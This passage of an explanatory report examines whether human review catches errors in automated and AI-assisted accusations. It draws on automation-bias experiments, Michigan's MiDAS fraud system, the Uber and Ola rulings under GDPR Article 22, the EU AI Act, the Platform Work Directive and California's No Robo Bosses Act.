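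Human review doesn't work if the records are gone. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which ran from floppy disks. According to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, the consultancy Kroll concluded in 2024 that Capture had probably been faulty too. When campaigners first raised the problem, the Post Office told them it had no information about the program, and they had to reconstruct its history from what former users had kept. A company that relies on a log to dismiss an employee should therefore keep the log, the rule that flagged the employee and the fault records for at least as long as the employee can challenge the decision.

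## What tests of human reviewers show

Most of the people who checked Horizon's figures never saw the records that could have exposed the errors. Experiments can show how well people review a machine's output when they can see the evidence. In many of these experiments, the researchers plant the machine's mistakes, so they know how many a reviewer should catch.

### Hiring staff with a biased adviser

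*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Human resources staff also often decide misconduct cases.

Before the main experiment, 528 members of the public acted as job and loan applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and played a game that measured how much borrowed money they would repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The "fair" kind ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" kind used both and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly.

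Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, alone or with advice from one of the models. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers warned those who used the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Even when either model rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant in only about 55% of cases. The biased advice still affected their choices. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, those with the fair model favoured neither sex, and those with the generic model favoured men.

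Gaudeul and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, rather than to automation bias. These professionals rejected almost half of the system's recommendations, partly to suit their own preferences, and most would have earned more by following them. A high override rate is therefore weak evidence that reviewers are catching errors, though a company could easily mistake it for vigilance.

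In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. This could matter in a misconduct case if the reviewer believes the company wants to uphold the accusation. Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions were right.

Participants in a University of Washington experiment followed the AI much more often, at least according to the headline of TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. Four of the five candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little reason to prefer anyone the AI had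 not recommended. Someone who reviews a misconduct case using only the alert and an AI summary has similarly little basis for disagreeing with the AI.

### Doctors who received wrong answers

Medical researchers have tested automation bias more directly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

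| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of these mammograms wrong. They could see the image each time, so missing evidence cannot explain the result. A security analyst who has seen a triage system get hundreds of routine alerts right may be at least as ready to trust it on an alert about a colleague.

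Training in AI does not prevent the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

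Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in half the cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The loss on the cases with errors may therefore have been about 28 points. The doctors were free to ignore the recommendations, and NEJM Clinician notes that about 70% of participants used them.

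Both experiments compare good advice with bad advice, so part of the gap comes from losing useful help rather than from being misled. To separate the two effects, researchers also need to measure how people do without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that made this comparison. Wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they had been before receiving it.

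### When people resist the machine

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research on two forms of automation bias. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. In the engineer's case, accepting a false accusation would be an error of commission. So would missing a real theft because the software had labelled it harmless. Missing a theft that never raised an alert would be an error of omission.

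Some groups reject correct advice from a machine more often than they accept incorrect advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found this among both cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the public, with automation bias in 3.9% of the cadets and 9.0% of the public. The study measured only errors of commission, so it cannot show how often either group would overlook something the machine had missed.

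*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real consultations, also found little sign that doctors deferred to the chatbot. A classifier could barely distinguish the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, which suggests that the doctors who used it were not simply copying it. But the similarity does not show that they would have caught a serious error.

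The effort of checking or correcting an answer may explain some of these differences. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone, although explanations can otherwise increase over-reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Elastic's one-click approval similarly makes agreeing easier than disagreeing.

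### People who check an AI agent's work

Tests with software developers are closer to what a security analyst does with an AI investigation. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants each completed six main tasks with a coding agent. Two tasks contained no defect, two contained an obvious one, and two contained a "silent" defect that was harder to notice. Participants resolved 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. Results varied between tasks, so the improvement may not apply to other kinds of work.

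Participants who knew the programming language Python better tended to oversee the agent more effectively. More experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. For misconduct cases, this suggests an employer should look for a reviewer who understands file access, handovers and the team's ordinary work, rather than one who just uses AI a lot.

A better display may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies in which people checked the work of AI agents. With a standard display of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

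Tools such as CLUE also show analysts the steps behind a conclusion. An analyst who reads a clear explanation and feels confident in it may be no more likely to have noticed the system's mistakes, but managers are likely to find that confidence persuasive.

### What security analysts ask a language model

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) provides the best field evidence on security analysts. It covers 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024 (SOC stands for security operations centre). The analysts asked about computer commands, typically what a command did, in about 31% of queries, and for help with writing in 22%. They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%.

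Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts want evidence and context but prefer to make the decision themselves. This is plausible, but other features of the study could also have kept the figure low. GPT-4 often lacked the facts needed for a verdict because it had no access to eSentire's internal systems and analysts could not give it confidential information. Its answers about commands also frequently pointed out suspicious behaviour, so an analyst could get something close to a verdict without asking for one.

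The study measured how analysts used GPT-4. It had no data on false positives, the speed of triage, or whether GPT-4 or the analysts reached the right answer. The participants were volunteers at one company, and one of them sent about 600 of the queries. CSIRO, the Australian research agency involved, plans a follow-up that will use two years of data and look more closely at analysts' experiences.

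GPT-4 answered analysts' questions, whereas newer triage systems deliver a verdict with the alert. The 4% figure therefore cannot show how analysts treat a verdict that is already on the screen when they open a case.

Some of the same researchers tested accuracy under controlled conditions in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), giving 34 people a phishing task and 24 an intrusion-detection task. With help from a language model, participants had fewer false positives in the phishing task and missed fewer attacks in the intrusion task. This is good evidence that AI can help non-experts identify threats, but the study did not test whether they would notice a false accusation.

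### MiDAS: fraud findings with and without staff

Michigan's unemployment agency provides a rare comparison between findings made by software alone and findings that involved staff. In October 2013, it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud in unemployment benefit claims.

According to Michigan Public (2015), MiDAS searched for cases in which a claimant's information did not match the employer's, and could then issue a fraud determination without human involvement. Fraud requires dishonesty, but a mismatch can come from a typing error or an employer's mistake. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest, so someone accused of taking $2,000 faced a penalty of $8,000 before interest. In 2014, the agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases, over five times the annual average.

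The agency stopped making automatic fraud determinations in August 2015. By then, MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Later reviews produced these results:

| | Determined by the computer alone | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 22,427 | 14,454 of about 28,000 |
| Fraud findings reversed | 20,965 | 6,872 |
| Share reversed | 93% | 47.5% |

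The first set of figures comes from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The second, an interim result, comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

The error rate was roughly half as high when staff were involved, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. Government Technology reports that the automatic determinations went back as far as 2007, and that a 2014 report described old cases as more complicated, partly because of converted data. There is also no sign that the agency assigned cases to staff at random. If staff mainly handled cases with stronger evidence, a smaller share of their findings would have been wrong even if they had caught no errors.

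"Some level of staff involvement" could also mean anything from telephoning the claimant and weighing the evidence to only entering information. The figures therefore do not measure how much error a proper review removed.

The second review was also only about half finished. The final share reversed would have been between about 25%, if the agency had upheld every remaining finding, and about 73%, if it had reversed them all. Anywhere in that range, the group with staff involvement would have had a lower error rate than the automatic group, but the cause would still be uncertain.

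Even when staff were involved, nearly half of the reviewed findings were wrong. A common cause was averaging quarterly wages, which the agency had done in 72% of the reversals. Suppose a claimant earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, lost her job and then claimed benefits. Averaging makes it look as if she earned $500 every week, including the weeks when she had no work. An employee who compared her claim with that average would confirm the mistake, much as the Post Office's auditors did with Horizon's figures.

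University of Michigan (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000, well above the 27,837 reversals in the table. Later reviews or a different way of counting may explain the gap. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit over MiDAS waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Michigan responded with a law that forbids the agency from concluding that someone committed fraud unless a person verifies it, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that such requirements can make matters worse.

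Green examined 41 laws, proposals and other official documents on human oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress that officials must be free to disagree with the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all three approaches assume people can reliably correct an algorithm's errors, and that research does not support this assumption. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges departed from algorithmic advice, they often did so to detain people whom the algorithm had recommended for release.

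He also objects that officials who doubt an algorithm may approve it because a person will check the results. If that person catches few errors, the review requirement has helped put a faulty system into use. When something then goes wrong, the agency can blame the employee who approved the result instead of the leaders who bought the system.

The worked example from the company with 10,000 employees shows how this could happen. About ten innocent people remained each month after AI triage, and a reviewer who cleared half of them would leave five. But if the company accepted a cheaper system because humans would review its results, and that system passed on 20 innocent people, the same reviewer would leave ten, as many as the original system left without a reviewer.

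Green, who does not want to hand these decisions to machines, proposes that an agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing and provide evidence that its form of human review works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the system. A private employer has no equivalent of public approval, but it could require evidence that its reviewers catch errors before it buys a product that relies on their review.

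*Better together* takes a more favourable view of human oversight under the EU's AI Act, connecting it with several kinds of fairness, including equal treatment, accountability and empathy. Some of these benefits do not depend on catching many errors. A reviewer can listen to an employee and take responsibility for the decision, which matters even if the original accusation was correct. That argument is weaker if the reviewer has no real power to change the result, because Green's concern about misplaced blame then applies.

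Review can probably also work better in misconduct cases than in Green's criminal justice examples, because an investigator can check whether the engineer had permission, whereas a judge given a risk score cannot check whether the defendant will commit a crime next year. Green himself mentions an evaluation in which staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

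His criticism of untested review is convincing, but it does not show that every kind of review will fail. A reviewer who can check facts independently has a better chance than one who can only agree or disagree with a score. Only testing can show whether that reviewer succeeds, so an employer should not assume the answer when it buys the software.

### Which ways of reviewing have evidence

A popular suggestion is that reviewers reach a view before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. Singh and colleagues also mention this benefit, but warn that delaying the AI's output can lead people to underuse good advice.

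A recent medical trial found no clear advantage in having clinicians give their own answers before seeing an AI's analysis. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians work through written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own answers first scored 82% after seeing it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about ten points. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference.

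The AI alone scored nearly 90%, so people in the trial could mostly do well by following it. The trial therefore does not show which order is better when the AI is wrong, the case that matters for false accusations. When clinicians gave the AI their answers before getting its second opinion, its list, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of their initial diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A reviewer in a misconduct case should therefore record her own view where the AI cannot read it.

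Warnings about a particular answer have better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors who had AI training, in which three of six ChatGPT recommendations contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on accuracy ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). It received both cues together, so the trial cannot show which one helped.

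The traffic light is a kind of second reviewer, but it would do little good if the models made the same mistake, as eight of ten did about Chris in Flynt's simulation. None of the experiments described here tested a second human reviewer. Adding one could plausibly help if that person worked separately, but the Horizon case showed that extra reviewers add little if they all accept the same wrong figure.

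Requiring reviewers to write down their reasons may also help, though these experiments did not test it. Explaining a decision makes it harder to approve a case without reading it, and gives the employee something specific to dispute. Reviewers should have to explain agreement with the machine as well as disagreement. If they only have to explain disagreement, they have a reason to accept the machine's answer, as the experiment on data labelling suggests. They also need to write the reasons themselves, rather than sign notes that software has filled out.

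The evidence for limiting caseloads is indirect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Reviewers with little time will probably find every output harder to verify, but the finding does not show how many cases one person can handle.

A limit would at least be practical for findings against employees. In the worked example, AI triage left about 27 people a month to review. At four hours each, that is about 108 hours, less than one full-time job. The company could not spend four hours on every security alert, but most alerts never lead to an accusation.

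Planted test cases have the clearest use, because they measure whether the other methods work. An employer could take closed cases with well-established answers, replace the names, and insert errors into some of the AI summaries. This would measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, which Elastic's accuracy figures leave out. If reviewers caught 20 of 50 planted errors, the employer could estimate the catch rate at 40%, give or take about 14 percentage points.

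The medical and coding experiments show that planted errors can reveal weak review. Planting errors in everyday work might also stop reviewers from assuming that the system is always right, but the experiments don't show that it makes them more careful. The employer would have to remove the planted cases before anyone acted on them, and should never invent an accusation against a real employee.

None of these experiments used workplace misconduct cases. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly describes research on human oversight in general as mostly conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. Errors were also common in the experiments, affecting 12 of 40 mammograms and three of six diagnoses, and reviewers may become less alert if errors are rarer in practice. Unlike a doctor with a written case, workplace reviewers may also know the accused employee, depend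 on the manager who wants her dismissed, or fear blame if they clear someone who later turns out to be a thief.

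## Uber and Ola drivers accused of fraud, and the European rules

Courts in Amsterdam had to decide whether anyone had properly reviewed the cases of four drivers whom the ride-hailing company Uber had accused of fraud. Uber's software had flagged the drivers, and Uber said two employees then had to agree before it closed an account. A district court accepted this as human involvement in 2021, but in 2023 an appeal court rejected it for three of the four drivers.

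The drivers relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It protects anyone whose personal data a company uses, so the drivers did not have to prove they were employees. The employment status of Uber drivers in the Netherlands was disputed for years, and Eurofound's *Uber ruling Dutch court rejects blanket employee status for drivers* (2026) records another appeal ruling on it in January 2026.

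### What Article 22 of the GDPR forbids

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made by software. It applies when three conditions are met:

- A company or public body has made a decision about a person.
- The decision rests solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting how reliable they are.
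- The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly serious way.

Dismissing an employee clearly has such effects, while closing a security alert normally doesn't.

Three exceptions allow software to decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Neither of these two exceptions helps an employer much with dismissals, because an employee can rarely refuse consent freely, and a company that has managers will struggle to show that it needed software to dismiss someone.

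Companies therefore tend to argue that a decision was not "solely" automated because an employee took part. European regulators anticipated this argument, and their guidelines require human involvement to be more than symbolic, as Zwenne (2022) notes in a lecture on profiling. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If staff rubber-stamp the software's output, the regulators treat the decision as fully automated.

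The regulators' test of meaningful human involvement in practice requires review by someone with the authority, information and time to reach a different result. The test concerns how a company organizes its review and sets no minimum for the share of errors that reviewers must catch. A well-trained reviewer with full authority could pass it and still miss most false accusations, just as the radiologists failed to catch most of the wrong suggestions about mammograms.

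### From a fraud signal to a closed account

According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary on the appeal by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber used software called ERAF, which applied dozens of rules to look for fraud. The software sent signals to Uber's operational risk team. Internal protocols required the team to examine other facts before confirming or ruling out fraud. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the district court case, adds that two members of the team had to agree before Uber closed an account.

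On paper, this process was stricter than those of some security teams, since a single investigator can mark an employee as a confirmed violator in Purview. But Uber sent three of the four drivers messages accusing them of fraud without explaining what they had allegedly done, and it told all four that its decision was final.

The district court ruled on March 11, 2021. The drivers did not contest Uber's description of its risk team, and Dutch civil courts treat uncontested statements as proven, as Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *The Ola & Uber judgments*. The court therefore accepted the description and found that the decisions were not fully automated. Gellert and colleagues considered this part of the case clear-cut because a whole team had made the decisions.

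The same court had reached the opposite result in a separate case that year. It ordered Uber to reinstate drivers within a week on the grounds that their dismissals were solely automated, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says* reports that the order covered five British drivers and one Dutch driver. Uber said it had not known about the case and that the court had given a default judgment that was "automatic and not considered".

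Neither ruling is good evidence about Uber's reviewers, because one court heard an undisputed account of their work and the other heard nothing from Uber.

### What the appeal court found missing

On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had profiled the drivers by using the software's data to evaluate their reliability and behaviour. It also ruled that the consequences were serious enough for Article 22, because Uber had ended the drivers' contracts and they could no longer earn money through its app.

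That left the question of what the two employees had done. Uber said that its risk team in Krakow, Poland, had investigated each case manually. The court found that Uber had not shown this to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in words quoted by TaxiPoint. Several things were missing:

- Uber did not explain how the employees had influenced the decisions about the three drivers.
- It did not make clear what qualifications the employees had.
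- The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them respond.
- According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, there were also no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had spoken to after a temporary block, before deciding whether to close their accounts.

The remaining driver lost his case. Uber said it had interviewed him before closing his account, which he did not dispute, and the court considered it plausible that a person had been involved. The interview was the main difference between his case and the others. An interview lets a driver supply facts that the software lacks, such as a passenger's request for an unusual detour. But the ruling does not show that his interviewer listened, and an employer would be wrong to conclude that a five-minute call makes any decision lawful.

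The ruling also did not settle whether any of the four drivers had committed fraud. Courts enforcing Article 22 examine how a company reached its decision, so an innocent person can lose if the process was good enough. The driver Uber interviewed may have been innocent, and a driver it treated unlawfully may have committed fraud.

After this case, an employer in Uber's position would need records showing who examined the accusation, what they opened, what the accused person told them and how often reviewers reject the software's accusations. The rejection rate is useful if the employer also knows roughly how accurate the software is. In the earlier worked example, AI triage left about 27 people a month, of whom 17 had broken a rule. A reviewer who upheld 26 of those accusations would have been wrong about at least nine. Upholding nearly all of them would be a strong sign that the review was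 symbolic, though upholding fewer would not prove that she had cleared the right people.

### Temporary blocks and deductions from pay

The appeal case was about permanent closures. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, later dealt with temporary closures after 171 French drivers took their complaints to a human rights organization. On August 21, 2026, the authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for automated decisions made between 2018 and 2022.

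*Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated in the investigation, describes the decisions the fine covered. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. The regulators found that no human took part in these decisions and that the deactivations seriously affected drivers, who could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

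The fine is large partly because Uber is a large company. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) calculates that it was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, when the legal maximum is 4%. Uber is appealing. It told the Associated Press, in *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026), that the policies ended years ago and that it now provides human reviews and a way to appeal.

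If the decision stands, companies can't assume that containment falls outside Article 22 just because it is temporary, since the test is its effect on the person. A contractor who is paid by the hour and can't log in for three weeks has probably suffered a serious effect, but an engineer who keeps her salary while her account is locked for an afternoon probably hasn't. Article 22 sets no number of hours at which a lock becomes serious. A company that needs software to lock accounts at night could reduce the risk by continuing to pay the employee and having someone review the lock the next morning.

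Ola, another ride-hailing company, used software that deducted pay from drivers for rides it classified as invalid. In March 2021, the district court held that these deductions seriously affected drivers because they changed what the drivers received under their agreement with Ola. The court found that the drivers had not proved a serious effect from Ola's systems for assigning trips, profiling drivers' earnings and detecting irregularities.

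The appeal court was more favourable to the drivers, who had asked for information about a "fraud probability score", among other things. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the three appeal rulings, reports that the court granted most of their requests. The court also held that the right to this information covers only fully automated decisions with serious effects, so it was treating scoring and allocation systems as such decisions.

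| Action | What came between the software and the effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uber closes three accounts for fraud | Two employees, with no shown influence | Automated decision (appeal court, 2023) |
| Uber closes a fourth account for fraud | Staff, including an interview | Human involvement plausible (appeal court, 2023) |
| Uber blocks accounts temporarily on suspicion of fraud | Nobody | Automated decision (regulator, 2026, under appeal) |
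| Ola deducts money for invalid rides | Nobody | Automated decision (district court, 2021) |

### When a score is itself the decision

A company might argue that its scoring software decides nothing because employees act on the scores. The EU Court of Justice rejected a version of this argument in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, the main German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision.

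The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to start, continue or end a contract. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have owed borrowers no explanation because it made no decision, and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated. A case can therefore fall under Article 22 even if a person takes the final decision, according to a Dutch government letter published by Staten-Generaal.

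Suppose the engineer's employer dismisses her because Purview gave her a high risk score. The manager who signs the letter has read only the score and a summary of the activity behind it. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the score itself could be the decision, even though a manager signed the letter.

The comparison is inexact because SCHUFA and the lender were separate organizations, whereas an employer usually runs its own insider-risk software and can be held responsible for both the score and the dismissal. This makes the gap that worried the Court smaller. But the difference would do little to help the employer, because the appeal court in the Uber case reached much the same result for a single company whose staff added nothing to the software's conclusion.

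Using a score only to choose which alerts an analyst reads first is easier to defend. In advice on Article 22, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) concluded that public bodies may let software select people for closer examination without a specific law, provided a person then makes a meaningful assessment. According to a government letter to the Dutch senate, published by Eerste Kamer, any consequences for the person selected may begin only after that assessment. The public body must also investigate the risk of discrimination beforehand and check for it periodically. This advice was not written for private employers, but they could sensibly follow it.

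The condition about consequences can be hard to meet. If a high score causes the software to notify the engineer's manager or restrict her account, the score has affected her before anyone has assessed the case. An employer can check how much its reviewers rely on the score by removing it from a few closed cases and asking other staff to decide them from the remaining evidence. If those staff can't justify the original findings, the reviewers probably relied mainly on the score.

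### The right to an explanation

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The district court ordered Ola to tell drivers the main criteria behind its deductions and the role each one played, so that they could check whether the decisions were correct. The appeal court required information about the factors and their relative weight at an aggregate level, complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for the decisions.

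Uber and Ola objected that this would expose trade secrets. Uber's concern was reasonable, since a fraudster who knows the exact rules can stay just below each threshold. But the court held that this concern did not justify withholding everything. Uber still did not comply, and in October 2023 the district court found it in breach. The penalties came to €584,000, according to the drivers' union (ADCU, *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*).

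The EU Court of Justice set a general standard for explaining automated decisions in February 2025, in a case about the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the assessor must explain, in an understandable way, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the assessor claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

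A good explanation for the engineer could be short. Her employer might tell her that the software counted 4,000 downloads when the normal daily figure was 60, raised her score because she had resigned, and would not have flagged the same downloads in another month. She could then dispute the count or give an innocent reason for the downloads, and the explanation would not help a thief much.

However, the appeal court read this right as covering only fully automated decisions, so an employer that adds a genuine reviewer may no longer have to explain the software. The driver whom Uber interviewed lost both his claim about human involvement and his claim to an explanation. Metikoš criticizes this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes, and points out that Austria's regulator took a broader view in 2020. His criticism is persuasive for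 misconduct cases, because a reviewer can misread a log just as software can, and the employee cannot correct either mistake without knowing what the log contained.

She would still have the ordinary right to a copy of her personal data, which can include logs of her activity. But the logs would not show how the software weighed each entry.

### Stronger rules for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further than Article 22. It covers people who find paid work through platforms, such as ride-hailing and food delivery apps, that use automated systems to organize that work. Member states must put it into national law by December 2, 2026.

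Under the directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any decision that does equivalent harm. The directive makes no exception for consent or for decisions necessary to a contract. Software could still warn Uber about possible fraud, but it could not block the account by itself, even for a night. This closes the gap that the temporary blocks exposed, but a platform also needs someone on duty at all hours in case it has to block a dangerous driver.

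The platform must give written reasons by the day such a decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

The directive also requires that the people who carry out the oversight have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and it bars platforms from dismissing or disciplining them for using that authority. A similar rule could have helped Second Sight, the accountants whom the Post Office dismissed.

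Most employees get none of these protections. The engineer works for an ordinary software company, so the directive does not cover her, even if her employer monitors her more closely than Uber monitors its drivers. A delivery rider with no employment contract can have stronger rights against automated suspension than a permanent employee in an office. The office worker usually has better protection against unfair dismissal, but that protection normally applies only after she has lost her job.

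### Monitoring and dismissal under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers ordinary workplaces. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to make decisions about promoting or dismissing workers, or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. Software sold to find insider risk probably qualifies. A system such as CLUE is harder to classify because its main purpose is to find intruders, though using it to check on three named contractors looks much more like monitoring workers.

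The Act exempts some systems that only perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. A vendor might argue that sorting alerts is preparatory, but a product that combines someone's resignation, past alerts and file activity into a personal risk score probably wouldn't qualify.

Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that a person can understand their limits, disregard or override their output, and stop them. Users must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Employers must assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority, and tell workers and their representatives before using such a system. The authority to override is useful, but the requirement on automation bias is weaker, because in the experiments on human reviewers, people often followed wrong advice even after training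 and warnings.

Employers who control the system's logs must also keep them for at least six months. That may be too short for an employee who challenges her dismissal a year later.

The Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. In 2023, Metikoš criticized the original proposal for lacking this right. The final version partly fills that gap, because the right can apply when a person makes the decision based on the system's output. Employees have to wait for it, however, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties for employment systems until December 2, 2027.

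### A proposed change to Article 22, and the British version

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A company could then rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. PPC Land suggests that the Uber case would have looked different under this text. The proposal would give Uber a better argument, but it keeps the right to ask for human intervention and contest the decision. The proposal had not become law when the regulator fined Uber.

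In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has already replaced the country's version of Article 22 with rules that generally allow automated decisions with serious effects, as long as the organization provides safeguards. It must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or union membership. The act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", a test that regulators already used.

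The British approach lets a person ask for human review afterwards, whereas Article 22 starts from a prohibition. The difference may be small for a refused phone contract, but it is large for a dismissal, because the employee has already lost her income when the review begins. A British employer that let software dismiss people would still risk claims for unfair dismissal, since tribunals ask whether the employer investigated reasonably before it acted.

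Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published guidance on monitoring workers in 2023. Under that guidance, employers should tell staff what they monitor and why, choose the least intrusive method that serves a clear purpose, and assess the risks before starting any monitoring that could seriously affect people. An employer that wanted to import performance reviews into Purview would therefore need to explain why alerts about the files were not enough.

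## California's No Robo Bosses Act

From July 1, 2027, an employer in California may not rely on software alone to discipline or dismiss an employee. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the rule into law on September 30, 2026, as Senate Bill 947 (SB 947), the No Robo Bosses Act. It covers fewer decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR, but it sets out what a reviewer must do when an employer relies mainly on software.

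GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. The act applies to automated decision systems, meaning software whose scores, classifications or recommendations assist or replace human judgement about people. An employer's duties depend on how far it relied on such a system:

- If it relied solely on the system, it broke the law.
- If it relied primarily on the system, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if it cannot corroborate it, or if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.
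- If the system played a smaller part, the act requires neither corroboration nor notice.

Suppose the engineer who downloaded 4,000 files works in California, and her manager dismisses her because insider-risk software gave her a high score. The dismissal is unlawful if nobody checked the score. But the act restricts only the use of the software's output, so an employer that discards a faulty score can still dismiss her for another reason, or for no stated reason if her contract and other laws allow it.

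### What counts as corroboration

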